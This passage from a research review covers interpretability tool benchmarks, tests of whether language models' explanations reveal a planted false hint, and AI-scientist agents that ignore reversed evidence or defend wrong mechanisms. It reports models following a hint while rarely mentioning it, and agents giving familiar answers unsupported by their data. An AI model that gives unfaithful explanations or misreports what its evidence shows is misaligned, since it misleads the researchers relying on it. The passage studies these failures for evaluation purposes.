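Gradients measure how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each fact. RelP (relevance patching) is a related method that also scores each fact's relevance. When explanations were absent or false, these two tools added roughly 3 to 5 points compared with using no tool. The other four tools changed the score by between −1.7 and +0.5 points.

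When models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked best. A tool that succeeds on such a model may therefore add nothing to what the model would have said. Zhong and colleagues put a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

Here *I* is the information the tool's output gives about the model's next answer, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new question already give. If *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), even a perfect predictor gains at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points, and if *I* is 0, it gains nothing.

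The tree vote is the most useful comparison for judging guesses. It collects decision trees that fit the ten examples and has them vote on each new question. It uses no information from inside the network and assumes only that the rule is a decision tree. It still performed about as well as plain gradients, and with false explanations it scored within 0.2 points of RelP.

Gradients did better at identifying the facts in the rule. For models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues used F1 to score how well the facts in the predicted rule matched those in the true rule. RelP reached 78.4%, gradients 73.6%, the tree vote 68.0% and the examples alone 61.6%. So gradients do supply evidence from the network beyond what the form of the rule provides. Much of this advantage disappeared in the final predictions, because a predictor also needs the cut-off values, such as a risk above 70.

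### Why most of the tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues examined the scores that each method gave to five of the facts about cars. They calculated how much of the variation depended on which fact it was, such as brand or colour, and how much more depended on whether the fact was in the rule:

| Method | Which fact it is | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
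| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens tended to give some facts high scores whether or not the model used them. The autoencoder features avoided that bias but still didn't show which facts were in the rule. The activation-reading tools in CHIVE had a similar weakness. Gradients helped because they measure how the answer changes when a fact changes.

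An automated search gives some evidence against another possible explanation for the result, poor use of the tools. Claude Code tried 78 ways to improve the predictor over about 25 hours. The best beat RelP by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and the search found no useful new source of information.

The study covers one small model, with every relevant fact named in the prompt. The predictor couldn't choose its ten questions. A researcher who could choose them might have worked out many of the rules without an internal tool, by changing one fact at a time.

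### An evidence standard set in advance

A model can explain its answer without mentioning what produced it, although people often assume that the explanation draws on that cause. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested this assumption with multiple-choice questions that began with a false hint, such as "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)." The hint made the three main models choose the wrong option it named 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked why they had chosen that option, two of the models mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and the third mentioned it 6.4% of the time.

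A model might still use the hint internally while writing its explanation. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the hint named. One intervention erased the activation's component along this direction, and another replaced it with the value from a run with a different hint. Eftekharizadeh measured how much each intervention changed the probabilities for the explanation's first token, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint in the prompt.

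Every result needed a control that went through the same procedure without the information in question. One control direction came from the same fitting method with the hint labels scrambled. The other was random but matched the typical spread of the activations. A model met the standard only if, in the same comparison:

- the 95% interval for the effect of the hint direction excluded zero
- the control had less than half that effect, even at the upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio
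- the 95% interval for the control's own effect lay between −0.10 and 0.10

Eftekharizadeh fixed these rules, the controls and the method of choosing layers before seeing the test questions, and analysed the test questions once per model. This prevents a researcher from trying layers and thresholds until an effect appears. The precaution mattered for Llama-3.2-1B, which showed a clear erasure effect of 0.0018 on earlier questions but no clear effect on the test questions.

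| Model | Notable effect, as a share of changing the hint | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None detected | Not met |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.01% | Not met |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Not met: scrambled labels gave 61–76% of the effect |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Met for replacement, not for erasure |

The most instructive result is for Llama-3.2-3B. Its fitted directions predicted differences between hints very well on new questions (R² = 0.95), and erasing them had a larger effect than erasing the random direction in all three draws of the controls. A researcher who used only the random control would have had a positive finding. But the control with scrambled labels showed that most of the effect didn't depend on which option the hint had named.

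Llama-3.2-1B met the standard when Eftekharizadeh replaced the hint's value. However, these edits were about three times as large as those made with the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those made with the random one, which could explain their larger effect. Changing which option the hint named also changed whether the hint agreed with the answer the model had to explain.

A separate experiment moved activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it. This shifted the output by 0.194, but activations from a run with a different hint shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect didn't depend on which hint was used, so the shift is weak evidence that the explanation uses the hint.

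Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as "not established" rather than as proof that explanations ignore the hint. That caution is justified because the tested layers were the ones where the hint was easiest to read. These tend to be early layers that still resemble the prompt, and the explanation may draw on the hint elsewhere. Every comparison also passed the third rule, which allows a control effect of 0.10, about 36 times the largest effect of the hint.

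### AI scientists that know the answer without the data

Pando removes the advantage of general knowledge. Experiments on AI agents in other sciences go further and make that knowledge conflict with the data.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, asked an agent which gene identifies the cells that line blood vessels. They had deleted the gene, PECAM1, from the dataset. The agent noticed that it was missing and chose PECAM1 anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

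One test used 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. Each question came with the original data, a version with the evidence removed, and a version with the evidence reversed so that a different option became correct. An answer counted as grounded in evidence if it was right on the original data, followed the reversed data, and either changed or came with a warning when the evidence was missing.

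Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Only 41% of their answers were grounded in evidence. The data may have added 12 points to the guess baseline of 83%. Unlike that baseline, the paired versions can show which correct answers depended on the data.

On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li also replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, in both the data and the question:

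| | Real names | Codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed data | 58% | 93% |
| Grounded in evidence | 39% | 69% |

Accuracy with the original data barely changed, so the agents could do the analysis. When the data had real names, the agents' knowledge of biology seems to have interfered with that analysis. Replacing the names with codes also removes other clues, so that knowledge may not be the only explanation.

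Most agents that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, so they did not seem to be distrusting the data for contradicting well-known facts, as a careful biologist might. Even when the reversed result was biologically ordinary, such as a shift in the proportions of cell types, agents followed it only 67% of the time.

The graders also favored the familiar answer. In nearly nine out of ten comparisons, the benchmark scored an agent that followed the reversed data lower than one that ignored it. Language model graders that read the analysis but graded against the original answer did much the same. They improved when Zhang and Li told them to judge whether the answer followed from the data.

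### Changed laws and false hints about physics

In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026), an AI agent had to find physical laws from simulated measurements with neutral variable names. Some simulations used altered laws, such as gravity that weakened with distance to the power of 2.3 instead of 2, and drag that grew with speed to the power of 1.6 instead of 1. Chauhan separately scored whether each proposed law predicted new data and whether it had the right form.

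The scores for prediction and for form often disagreed. With altered drag, all five proposed laws predicted well, but only one had the right form. In one run, the agent fitted a power of about 1.54 but chose the familiar linear law because it was simpler. That law's errors on new data were 0.02 and 0.08, both within the limit of 0.10. With altered gravity, four of the five laws had the right form but only one predicted well enough, perhaps because small errors build up over many orbits.

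Even new data may therefore fail to show that a familiar law is wrong if that law and the correct one predict nearly the same results. Chauhan doesn't claim that familiarity caused the errors. Only 23 of the 60 planned runs had started, and only two runs with the ordinary laws were complete, too few for a comparison.

Eulig (2026), in *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simulated particle detector and asked it how to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light. In five runs, the instructions included a false claim that electrons produce a larger share of early light. All five agents rejected the claim based on the evidence. One then based its method on the spread of arrival times, and said that the geometry of a muon's track spreads them over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own data, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds at the closest distance.

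An agent can correct someone else's false belief and still defend a false mechanism of its own. Eulig found that agents reached a correct result but proposed a wrong mechanism in four of 20 runs with Claude and three of eight with Gemini models. All the runs used the same simulation and one person classified them, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Eulig proposes working out what the agent's stated mechanism predicts under a condition that the agent didn't use as support, then comparing the prediction with data. This check exposed four of the seven cases. Exposing the other three required someone who already knew the right quantity to measure. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so their success rate on new cases is unknown.

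### What carries over to neural networks

Eulig's check applies directly to induction heads, where the equivalent is changing the length of the repeated block. As in physics, passing doesn't prove the mechanism. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) also recommends testing what a hypothesis implies under unseen conditions. It warns that grading an agent by agreement with a source paper may reward familiarity with the paper, which is also a problem for agents that explain published circuits. The drag results show that the new condition also has to be one where the rival explanations predict different outcomes.

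Relabeling a model's components would help less than these tests. Researchers can renumber the attention heads within a layer without changing what the network does, so an agent could no longer find a Name Mover in GPT-2 small by remembering that head 9.9 is one. But it would still see the task and the order of the layers, which are enough to guess most of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

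Reversed evidence is the hardest part to copy. Zhang and Li's questions were about the supplied dataset, so editing the dataset changed the right answer. A question about GPT-2 small is about the network, so editing the tools' output would leave the right answer unchanged and only supply false readings. An agent that distrusted those readings might be right. The noise test on published circuits had the same problem. A fair reversal needs a different network that lacks the familiar mechanism. Researchers can build one, as they did for Pando and AgenticInterpBench, but they must check that training produced the mechanism they intended. Chauhan could compare each answer with the equation in the simulator, whereas several algorithms may fit a trained network equally well.

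### The case for priors, and the risk of trick questions

None of these results means that researchers should ignore what they know. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for building understanding and object only to leaving it untested. Chauhan describes scientific priors as a useful bias that lets a search cover a huge number of possible laws. Bayes' rule shows how a prior should combine with evidence:

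odds after the data = odds before the data × how much better the new explanation predicts the data

Suppose the familiar explanation starts out 100 times as likely as a new one, and the data are 20 times as probable under the new one. The familiar explanation is still five times as likely, so a researcher may reasonably keep it. But reporting the data as support for it would be wrong, because they favor the new one.

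Tests made up only of exceptions can also mislead. Suppose a familiar explanation is true of 95 out of 100 networks. Someone who always gives it would be right 95% of the time on a random sample, but would score zero on a test of the five exceptions. Always rejecting it would earn a perfect score on that test, despite failing badly on ordinary networks. Chauhan's full design deals with this by pairing every altered law with the ordinary one, so an agent can't do well by always rejecting the familiar explanation.

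Planted mechanisms may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools which fail on Pando's simple rules are unlikely to succeed on harder, real cases. But the activation-reading tools did better on implanted secrets than on natural behaviour, so a tool that finds a planted mechanism may still miss a natural one.

Exceptions that arise in ordinary training avoid this problem because nobody designed them to be surprising. In the study of group multiplication, for instance, many of the networks trained on S5 didn't fit the best available explanation.
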